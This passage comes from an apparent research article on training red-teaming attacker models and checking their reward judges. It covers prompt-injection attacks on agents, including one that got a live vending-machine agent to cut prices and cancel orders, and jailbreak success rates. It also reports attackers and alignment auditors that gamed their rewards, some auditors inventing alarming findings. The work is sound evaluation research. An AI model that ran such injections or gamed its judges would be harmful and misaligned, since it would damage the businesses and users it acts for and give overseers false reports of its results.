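Against the last three models, training made the attacker worse. With ten tries per task against GPT-5 Nano, the untrained attacker with strategic instructions succeeded on 15.4% of tasks, while the trained attacker succeeded on 3.1%. A tester who used only the trained attacker would have underestimated this model's weaknesses, even though the program had checked every success correctly.

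### Rare successes

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) explain why prompt injection needs a check on the target's actions. Many jailbreak methods raise the probability that the target begins its reply with an agreeable phrase. But an injected instruction has to produce one particular tool call, such as an email to the attacker's address, and the target can reply agreeably without making that call. They write that a reward for compliance "only weakly approximates" the goal.

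The drawback of checking for the exact call is that nearly every early attempt fails, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. Their system, AutoInject, fills this gap with a comparison. It keeps the best attack found so far, and GPT-4o-mini estimates the probability that each new attack is more likely to work than that one. The reward is

R = α × attack success + β × user's task completed + γ × probability of beating the best attack

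On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing the comparison lowered the success rate from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano, and from 36.6% to 25.0% against the harder GPT-5-nano. So GPT-4o-mini's guesses were useful where successes were rare.

Its guesses also have the most influence in those conditions. If every attack in a group fails and the user's task turns out the same way each time, only the last term varies. GRPO then cancels that term's weight, γ, as it does the weight of a small diversity bonus. Chen and colleagues adjust γ during training so that the comparison won't dominate real successes, but this doesn't help in such a group. The attacker learns to write whatever GPT-4o-mini rates as promising until an attack succeeds. A mistaken guess can waste training, but it can't inflate the reported success rate, which comes from AgentDojo's check.

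Repeated tries can still make verified results look better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the user's original task 98.5% of the time under attack, compared with 75.0% without an attack. Chen and colleagues attribute such increases to the reward for completing the user's task. Selection probably contributed too, because the attack system made up to 260 tries on each task and stopped once an attack achieved both goals.

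AutoInject also found narrow attacks. One recurring string worked on up to 70 combinations of task and goal against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Chen and colleagues trace it to examples they had supplied.

### Limits of a correct check

An automated check tests only the conditions written into it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly on matching exact text, function calls or the state of the simulated environment. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task that counts as a success only if the attacker's mail server ends up with an exact copy of every unread email in the victim's inbox, so an attack that steals all but one of the emails scores zero. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that AgentDojo also counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack, even though the target tried to send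 the money.

These rules make false successes rare, but they also miss real weaknesses. In training, a near miss gets the same reward as a refusal, so the attacker may abandon an approach that a criminal could fix by correcting one digit of an account number. *Render Before Reading* also reports a looser count that includes attempts with wrong or incomplete details. If this count were used as the reward, the attacker would keep trying such approaches, but it would also be rewarded for attempts that could never have done any damage.

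The test setting can affect results as much as the rule for judging success. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before it acted, which AgentDojo doesn't allow for. *Render Before Reading* recorded no successful attacks on this model under the usual instructions, but the researchers saw that it often put off financial actions because details were missing. They then told it that it had enough information and should not ask. The zero under the usual instructions could mean that the model recognised the attack, or only that nobody answered its question. Asking first may be a good defence, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but whether it works depends on the user's reply.

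An attacker can also hack its reward by exploiting the rule itself, even when no language model acts as judge. Wallace and colleagues trained some of their attackers to make a target break its developer's instructions, with a program checking for violations. One set of instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this.

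In another of their examples, the target had to reply in valid JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets. The attacker asked for an object nested at least 50 levels deep, which can make a model lose count of its brackets. The program correctly marks the reply as breaking the rule, but the target broke it by miscounting, not because the attacker persuaded it to disobey the developer.

Verified outcomes avoid the problems with judges only for attacks that end in an action. Jailbreaks usually have no action to check, so GPT-Red's jailbreak training still uses a rubric that scores how close a reply comes to the most harmful answer possible.

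### GPT-Red outside its training tasks

GPT-Red's prompt-injection training rewards it for causing what OpenAI calls "a valid failure", and rewards the models it attacks for both resisting the attack and completing their original task. If those models were rewarded only for resisting, they could become perfectly safe by ignoring every email and web page.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public competition in which people had planted attacks for AI agents to read. The scenarios and goals differed from those in training, and the target was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

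Some of this lead comes from being able to try out drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was trained from, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try out drafts. GPT-Red, which could also try out drafts, did better still. The competition also fixed the scenarios in advance. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not, and this comparison did not measure that ability.

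They also tried GPT-Red on a working business. Andon Labs had built an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with customers over Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three.

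This is better evidence than a high training score, because a quirk in the training program's checks could not have changed a price in a real shop. But the test covered only one agent, the simulation closely matched that agent, and people had chosen the goals. The test provides little evidence about whether GPT-Red would notice a weakness that nobody had asked it to look for.

### Does a changing target force variety?

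A target that learns can change which attack pattern works best. In the earlier example, one pattern works 60% of the time and the other 50%, so the attacker gradually drops the second. If the target trains on the first pattern until that pattern works only 40% of the time, the second becomes the better choice and the attacker has to switch.

Switching produces variety over the whole run, but not necessarily at any one moment. The attacker could use one pattern at a time and return to the first once the target no longer resists it. In one of Wallace and colleagues' experiments, the success rate dipped each time the target learned to resist the current approach and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the target, which suggests that the attacker was improving rather than cycling through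 the same patterns.

Training against several targets at once can encourage variety more directly, provided that the targets have different weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks that succeeded against each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, because the attacker had learned to fit its attacks to the model it was attacking.

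*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents Self-RedTeam, which uses one model as both attacker and target. Its headline result is that the attacks were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. That figure is based on embeddings, so an attacker can raise it by varying the topics of its attacks. The count of labelled strategies mentioned earlier, 4.6 compared with 1.9, is stronger evidence that the attacks differed in method.

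However, a changing target was not enough by itself to ensure diverse attacks. Self-RedTeam's attacker normally reasons in private before it writes. A version without this reasoning also trained against a changing target, but it produced the least diverse attacks of all the versions compared.

The attacker with the fixed target was supposed to disguise harmful requests and make harmless ones sound alarming, without changing the intent of either. By the end, only about half of its rewrites kept the original intent, although the reward included a term for keeping it. The researchers suspect that the rewrites became less faithful because this helped the attacker win more often.

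The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee of safety. The attacker and the target play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and a plain refusal scores zero for the target. If some prompt drew a reply that scored below zero, the attacker would gain by using that prompt, and the target would then gain by refusing it. So when neither side can improve, no prompt can draw a reply that scores below zero. The guarantee covers only the score, so if the judge gives a harmful reply a positive score, the game can settle with the target still giving that reply.

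### Comparing two replies

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to making the attacker and target play a zero-sum game. If the target loses whenever its reply is neither helpful nor a good refusal, the attacker can win by making the target write gibberish. In their system, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the target treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful, so gibberish doesn't help the attacker.

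AdvGame also changes what the judge does. The attacker writes two versions of a request, the target answers both, and the judge chooses between the results. The usual model of such choices is

P(a beats b) = σ(R(a) − R(b))

Here R is an underlying score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so an error that raises both by the same amount cancels. GRPO also removes a shared error when it subtracts the group's average, so this can't be the whole advantage of comparisons. The judge may also be more consistent when it sees both results together and can apply one standard to them.

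Paulus and colleagues tested almost exactly this. In one version, the judge scored the two replies separately and the program picked the higher-scoring one, with the rest of the training unchanged. The table gives the attack success rate against the trained target, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on three sets of jailbreaks.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
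| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Judge compares replies | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Judge compares replies, attacker doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

On all three sets, separate scoring hurt the target's safety more than freezing the attacker's skill did. Separate scoring had given both models higher rewards on validation prompts during training, but each version was scored by its own kind of judge, so the rewards were not comparable. Paulus and colleagues take the result as a sign that separate scores are easier to hack, though they don't claim that this always holds. Because the results measure the target's safety, they don't show directly which model exploited the judge, or how.

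Other research points the opposite way. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise*, had four open models judge pairs of chatbot replies, then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the replies, but in 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, where both replies followed their instructions equally well, judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring separately, but called a tie for 2% to 7% when comparing the replies.

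A judge forced to choose between equally good replies can also be inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) tested two OpenAI models that gave two sets of replies average scores less than 0.4 points apart out of ten. The models still chose winners, and often changed their choice when they judged the same pair again.

This matters early in red-teaming, when most attacks fail. If two attacks both get a flat refusal, a judge that must pick one will base its choice on something else, such as a confident tone, and training will reinforce it. Allowing ties helps only if the judge uses them. This doesn't contradict AdvGame's results, because Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily irrelevant features sway a judge, not what happens when a model trains against it. Comparisons seem to remove some errors and magnify others, and which effect is larger probably depends on how much the two attempts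 really differ.

### Auditors that invented findings

The clearest case of hacked scores comes from alignment auditing, which is closely related to red-teaming. An auditor is a language model that questions another model over many turns to check it for hidden or unwanted behaviours. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as an auditor.

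They began with two absolute rewards. One used a measure from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to score how concerning an investigation's results were, with ordinary production models as targets. The other was a yes-or-no reward on targets whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. Auditors hacked both by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to describe conclusions they had not established.

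A concern score is easy to hack because the auditor helps create what the score measures. An auditor that pressures a target into a confession gets an alarming transcript whether or not the confession is true. Rosu and Wang grouped 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that the auditor trained on the concern score had drifted into forced confessions and failed investigations. The one trained on the yes-or-no reward had become aggressive and manipulative.

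They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, which proved more robust. Both investigations have the same behaviour to find, so an alarming subject gives neither an advantage, and the judge can focus on which auditor did better work.

Even with comparisons, an auditor that always reports a problem is never wrong to do so if every target has something to find. Rosu and Wang therefore mixed in targets with no planted behaviour, which they found necessary to keep false alarms low. In the best version, these targets made up half of each training batch.

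| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism | 14.0, up from 4.6 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Realism improved even though the reward did not target it separately. This is a good sign, because reward hacking usually raises the rewarded score while making everything else worse. But if realism is on the same scale as audit quality, both auditors still run investigations that look artificial.

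False alarms matter more outside training, where most models have no planted behaviour. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 hide a problem and an auditor finds nine of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 20% of the clean models, it reports 198 problems that don't exist, compared with about ten if the false-alarm rate is 1%.

Harmless targets might also have improved the two absolute rewards, since using them penalises invented findings directly. How well they work depends on which targets the testers choose. An auditor could learn to recognise a planted instruction from the odd way it makes a model talk, and then miss a behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Rosu and Wang report that their auditor also worked in different auditing software, on harder targets whose behaviours researchers had added by fine-tuning. It had therefore learned more than the quirks of planted instructions, but it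 could still miss behaviours that nobody added on purpose.

The best auditor also converged on one method, which was to treat the target's replies as data and run controlled experiments that varied one scenario after another. Auditors that trained on several families of target used a wider range of strategies. Converging on a sound method is less worrying than converging on a single attack, because the method can uncover many different behaviours.

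## How to test whether a proxy tracks harm

Even a well-designed reward needs checking, because the attack model may find an unexpected way to hack it. Testers can't detect this from the score alone, since it rises both when the attacks improve and when the judge wrongly counts more of them as successful. They have to estimate separately, at several points in training, how often the attacks actually work.

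### Deciding what to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming with a clinical trial. A trial reports how many of its participants survived for three years, but doctors want to know the survival rate among all similar patients. Statisticians call the rate among all patients the estimand and the rate in the trial an estimate of it. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and many studies never say what it estimates. To avoid this, testers should specify three things:

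- the success criteria, meaning which replies count as failures
- the range of goals that the attacks are meant to cover
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries it gets

For an attack model in training, testers could estimate the share of single attacks, over a fixed list of goals, that make the target comply with a harmful request. Testers who want to know whether the target's instructions are correct or pose a real danger need different success criteria.

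Changing the test conditions changes what a success rate measures. The Generation Exploitation paper reported that its attack succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But the comparison used 392 sampled replies per request for Generation Exploitation and one for GCG. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate from a smaller Llama 2 model without any attack, by sampling 50 highly random replies to each plain request. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a comparison by Chu and colleagues reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

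The goals also have to represent the harm that testers care about, a property called content validity. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies, and reported success rates of 31% to 52% without any attack. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps or how adult websites charge their subscribers. In the political activities category, jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. An attacker trained on requests like these could earn a high reward without causing a failure that matters, even if the judge measured compliance perfectly.

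A judge may make more mistakes on one system than on another, which can distort comparisons between them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and, where relevant, each attack method. Researchers who track an attacker through training should also report them for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the attacker), because training changes which replies the judge receives.

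Testers who only want to prove that a failure exists don't need to test the proxy, because one harmful reply that a person has read and confirmed is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves this purpose and need not measure anything. But a developer who trains an attacker on a judge's verdicts relies on those verdicts thousands of times, so the judge needs testing even if no one publishes a success rate.

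### Labelling replies from several checkpoints

A basic test has five steps:

1. Save the attacker before training, at several points during training and at the end. Have each copy write the same number of attacks, for the same goals, against the same unchanged target.
2. Take random samples of the replies that the judge flagged and of those it did not flag.
3. Shuffle the samples and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdict or the checkpoint.
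4. Plot the judge's success rate and the rate estimated from the labels on the same chart.
5. Score all the replies again with a judge and a diversity measure that played no part in training, and test the training judge on replies known to be harmless.

The attacker should not have trained on the goals. The target has to stay the same because otherwise a fall in the true success rate could mean the target had improved.

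A single check at the end of training won't show when the proxy stopped tracking harm, and a single check midway may come before that happens. Beigi and colleagues plotted proxy and true performance for three kinds of reward hacking outside red-teaming. When models learned to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, the two curves stayed together for a long time before separating. When they learned to write longer answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. When they learned to exploit the tests for their code, true performance dropped abruptly below its level before training.

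Labellers who know that the judge flagged a reply may look harder for something wrong with it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers saw the original request instead of the attack, which stops the attack's wording from influencing them. They labelled only flagged replies to save money, but labelling a random sample of the unflagged replies costs much less than labelling them all, and most refusals take only seconds to read.

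### A worked correction

Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 attacks at each of two checkpoints, and people label a sample of the replies.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 400 | 700 |
| Harmful share of flagged replies | 60% | 35% |
| Harmful share of unflagged replies | 5% | 5% |
| Estimated harmful replies | 240 + 30 = 270 | 245 + 15 = 260 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 40% | 70% |
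| Success rate estimated from labels | 27% | 26% |

The judge's success rate rises by 30 percentage points, while the estimated true rate falls by one. The general estimator is

true rate = p × h₁ + (1 − p) × h₀

Here p is the share of replies that the judge flags, h₁ is the harmful share of the labelled flagged replies, and h₀ is the harmful share of the labelled unflagged ones. With n₁ and n₀ labels in the two groups, the standard error is

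SE = √[p² h₁(1 − h₁) / n₁ + (1 − p)² h₀(1 − h₀) / n₀]

With 100 labels in each group, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points for the early estimate and 3.4 for the late one. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 32% early and 19% to 33% late. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 4.1 points, so the true rate may have risen or fallen by several points but almost certainly did not rise by 30.

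These figures treat the 1,000 attacks as the whole population. If the attacks are a sample of everything the attacker could write, the variance has an extra term, p(1 − p)(h₁ − h₀)² / 1,000. This term raises the early standard error to 2.5 points and leaves the late one at 3.4.

A label helps most in a large group where harmful and harmless replies are mixed, which at the late checkpoint is the flagged group. Labelling about 167 flagged replies and 33 unflagged ones would cut the late checkpoint's standard error to 2.8 points. Labelling 200 replies at random, without using the judge, would give 3.1 points, which is still better than splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged replies. Testers don't know the best split in advance, but a few dozen labels are enough for a rough guess.

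The formula also understates the uncertainty when people find no harmful replies in a group. If they find none among 100 unflagged replies, that group adds nothing to the standard error, although the true share could be as high as 3%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem by adding one success and one failure to each labelled group before calculating the interval.

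*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler correction, which multiplies the judge's success rate by its precision. In the worked example, this gives 24% early and 24.5% late, but it leaves out the harmful replies that the judge missed, which make up 3% of all replies early and 1.5% late. Missed harm earns no reward, so training may well make it rarer, and correcting for precision alone will then overstate the attacker's improvement.

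The omission matters far more when the judge misses many harmful replies. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge in Gao's comparison, correcting for precision alone gives a success rate of just under 8%, although people found 45% of the replies harmful.

### Why old labels mislead

Labelling every checkpoint is expensive, so testers may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that allows this under certain conditions. It rearranges the equation that links the measured success rate to the true one, α:

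α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This works even if the true success rate has changed since people labelled the data. But the judge's verdict must depend only on whether a reply is really harmful, or at least its error rates must stay the same. Reward hacking violates this condition by raising the judge's false positive rate.

In the worked example, the early labels imply a TPR of 88.9% and an FPR of 21.9%. Using these to correct the late score of 70% gives 72%, which is further from the true rate of 26%. Reusing the early values of h₁ and h₀ gives 43.5%, which is also much too high. By the late checkpoint, the FPR has risen to 61.5%, and measuring that change requires new labels.

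*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in real data. Mistral Large judged whether two other language models had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that deficit to 33.0 points. This wrong result looked conclusive because the confidence interval for the corrected difference ran from −49 to −19 points.

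Fiedler recommends checking a quantity called Youden's J before trusting any correction:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless replies equally often. The correction divides by J, so a J close to zero magnifies every error. In the biology test, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In the worked example, J falls from 0.67 to 0.33 during training.

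A large difference in J is a clear warning against sharing error rates, but a small difference does not make sharing them safe. On mathematics questions, the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates turned a true difference of +0.3 points into −8.9. Neither model in this test had trained against the judge, and an attacker that had could shift the error rates much more.

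### Second judges and harmless controls

A second judge can score every reply at every checkpoint at low cost. If the training judge's success rate rises from 40% to 70% while the second judge's stays near 30%, either the attacker is exploiting the training judge or the second judge is missing the new attacks. Labels are especially useful where the two judges disagree. Testers can divide the replies into four groups by the two verdicts, label a sample from each, and weight each group's harmful share by the group's size. This keeps the estimate of the overall harmful share valid even if they label a larger fraction of the disagreements.

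Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence, because published audits have found that judges often make the same mistakes. A measure may also become less reliable even if it is kept out of training. In preliminary experiments at Aether Research, described in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a held-out deception probe less reliable. Training against the probe could also degrade the monitor. The researchers advise against relying on a held-out measure without evidence or a theoretical reason to think it will stay reliable.

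Testers can also spoil a held-out judge by using it to choose between checkpoints. The checkpoint with the highest score is more likely than the others to have gained from the judge's mistakes, so that score will tend to be too high.

Testers don't need to label replies that are harmless by construction. For example, they can pair each attack with a fixed refusal and run the judge on each pair. Any flag is a false positive, and because the refusal never changes, the attack's text must have caused it. If the judge flags none of 600 harmless replies, its false-positive rate on replies of that kind is probably below 0.5%.

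However, using plain refusals as controls does little to test how the judge handles the unusual replies that a trained attacker elicits. Much harder controls are replies from late in earlier training runs that the judge flagged but people found harmless. Harmless targets can act as similar controls during training.

### Changing the form or the content

Testers can also edit a flagged reply and see whether the verdict changes. The edit should change either the reply's form or its content, but not both.

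| Edit to a harmful reply | Correct verdict afterwards |
|---|---|
| Remove the headings and dramatic tone, but keep every instruction | Still harmful |
| Keep the headings, tone and length, but replace the instructions with harmless ones | Harmless |

The results are most informative when testers compare them across checkpoints. If removing the headings and changing the tone reverses 5% of the judge's "harmful" verdicts early in training and 40% late in training, the attacker has moved towards replies that the judge flags for their presentation. People should check a sample of the edits, because a language model asked to change the tone might also drop an important instruction, and the verdict should then change.

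Yan and colleagues made a similar edit by replacing the facts in harmful answers with invented ones, but a judge that measures compliance should still flag the edited answers. Replacing dangerous instructions with a soup recipe avoids this problem because the recipe is harmless under any definition.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested automatic detectors on agents in games and simulators, where a program can measure the true objective. One of the six detectors raises an alarm when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, measured over 50 time steps, falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Another flags unusual sequences of actions. A revised version of the work extends the approach to language models with Evaluator Stress Tests, which use controlled edits to distinguish score changes caused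 by form from those caused by real changes in content.

In the games and simulators, three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. The detectors flagged 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged contained it. The researchers chose the detection thresholds by cross-validation on the same episodes, so these figures may be slightly optimistic. For the other 13,091 episodes, they counted an episode as reward hacking if at least three detectors flagged it, which they acknowledge is circular.

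Shihab and colleagues could compare proxy and true reward at every step, but red-teamers have true labels for only a few hundred replies. An alarm that is wrong about one time in five is still useful for choosing which replies people should read. Letting it cancel rewards automatically would be risky, because the attacker would lose credit for some real failures.

A score can also be designed to ignore form by sorting text into classes by meaning. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) uses published classes of this kind in safety audits of online platforms, which may try to manipulate the audit's metric. Its tests are synthetic, and the main ones assume that no class contains both harmful and harmless content. This would be hard to guarantee for a target model's replies, because one missing detail can make dangerous instructions useless.

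### Training a model to find the judge's flaws

Edits test only the weaknesses that testers think of. Beigi and colleagues instead trained a language model, the Hacker, to find answers that a fixed reward model overrates. A second model, the Auditor, learned to tell these exploits from good answers. The Auditor receives the reward model's internal activity just before the final score, not the text itself, and this activity may contain information that the score leaves out. The Hacker gets a larger reward when its answer scores high and the Auditor doesn't detect the exploit, so both models improve.

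One study compared three ways of telling 500 good answers from 500 exploits. The reward model had scored all 1,000 above 0.85. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Good answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's own score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's result follows from how the researchers selected the answers, but the gap between GPT-4 and the Auditor suggests that the internal activity contains useful evidence. However, the Auditor may have succeeded partly by learning to recognise the Hacker's writing, since the good answers came from an existing dataset and the exploits presumably came from the Hacker.

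Multiplying the reward by a power of the Auditor's confidence also improved training. The share of a Llama model's programs that exploited the tests instead of solving the problem fell from 56.9% with ordinary training to 18.4% with the Auditor. The share that passed separate tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%.

Beigi and colleagues did not test the method on red-teaming. An Auditor trained on flattery was fairly good at detecting padded answers, but Auditors did little better than chance when trained on code and tested on either of the other two tasks, or the reverse. A red-teaming judge would therefore probably need its own Auditor. The method also requires access to the judge's internals, which rules out proprietary models available only through an online service.

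Testers without that access could still train a Hacker, for instance by having it write only about gardening and rewarding it when the judge rates its text as harmful. Almost every success would be a false positive, and people could read a sample to learn what the judge reacts to.

### Recounting strategies

A diversity score also needs a defined quantity to estimate, such as the number of different ideas among attacks that actually succeed. Testers can take attacks that people have confirmed as successful, convert them to lowercase, delete text unrelated to the goal, and recalculate the score. If the attacks differed mainly in the deleted text, the score will fall sharply.

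Text that looks irrelevant may still help an attack, for instance by distracting the target. To check, testers should delete the text and run the shortened attack several times. If it succeeds less often than the original, the text was helping and should be restored. Otherwise, the text was filler. The same test can identify recognised strategies that an attack model added only to gain a bonus.

People then group the shortened attacks by strategy, without knowing which checkpoint they came from. Suppose 90 of 100 attacks use one strategy, five use a second and five use a third. The entropy of the strategy labels is 0.57 bits, so the effective number of strategies is 2^0.57, or about 1.5. It would be 3 if the three strategies were equally common.

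The count depends on how finely people divide strategies. Tava sorted attacks into seven broad families, while Song and colleagues used a list of 397 strategies, so their counts aren't directly comparable. Testers should fix the categories before they see the results, with room for new ones, and apply them to every checkpoint. They should also sample the same number of successful attacks from each one, because a larger sample will usually contain more of the rare strategies.

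A diversity measure not used in training is a useful addition to this count but can't replace it, because filler also misled the held-out rater in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

### Cost and disagreement

Labelling 200 replies from each of five checkpoints requires 1,000 labels. At two minutes per reply, this takes one person about 33 hours, or two people 67 hours in total if both label everything. That is modest compared with a training run that involves tens of thousands of attacks. But halving the standard error requires four times as many labels, and some replies need an expert.

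Using a judge does not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction gives a more precise estimate than having people label a random sample of the same size. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of reply must be at least 85% accurate, even in the best case, where the true rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, which collects people's preferences between chatbot replies, met their condition. The estimator in the worked example largely avoids this problem if testers label flagged and unflagged replies in proportion to their numbers.

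At least two people should label part of the sample independently. The percentage of replies on which they agree can be misleading, because most unflagged replies are harmless. If each person marks 5% of these replies as harmful at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. An observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa slightly below 0 if chance alone predicted slightly more than 90%. The experts who labelled episodes for Shihab and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85.

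Labellers are likely to disagree most about partial answers. On the five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a reply that seems to engage with the request but avoids complying gets a 2, which counts as harmless. A reply that gives some relevant information with many caveats gets a 3, which counts as harmful. Written examples of both would help, as would a short test for new labellers like the one in that paper.

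Labellers will still disagree about some replies, and testers should report how much this changes the results. Suppose two people label 100 flagged replies from the early checkpoint, agree that 50 are harmful and disagree about another 20. If the harmful share of unflagged replies is still 5%, the estimated success rate is 23% when the disputed replies count as harmless and 31% when they count as harmful. A third person could settle each dispute, but publishing only the final estimate would hide how much it depends on that person's judgement.

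### When the labels and the score diverge

In the worked example, the judge's success rate is 13 percentage points too high early in training and 44 points too high late in training. The first 13 points are existing error, and the other 31 appeared as training continued. Testers should check the labels before attributing the gap to the attacker. Labellers may miss harm in a language they can't read or in code they haven't run. The labellers and the judge may also use different definitions of success, for instance if the judge measures only compliance and the labellers also require correct instructions.

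If the labels are reliable, the late attacker is no better than the early one by this measure, and far more of its reported successes are false. The early checkpoint is the safer choice unless the late attacker finds kinds of failure that the early one doesn't. When testers choose among many checkpoints by labelled success rate, they should label new replies for the top-scoring one, because its high rate may be partly or wholly due to luck.

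Testers should next read the false successes, which make up about 455 of the 700 late flags. If many of them share a topic, tone or format, testers can change the judge's instructions or train it on corrected examples. They then need new labels to test the repaired judge, since it will do well on the examples used to repair it. They also need to train an attacker against the repaired judge and repeat the whole test, because that attacker may find a different flaw. In the meantime, false successes should stay out of the target's training data.

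A team that can't run another round can still report a weaker claim. Fiedler advises doing this when the diagnostics look bad, instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result. If people had labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies from the late checkpoint, they would have confirmed 40 real failures, 35 of them flagged and five unflagged. Those 40 replies prove that the target can fail, but the judge's 70% is not a usable estimate of how often it does.
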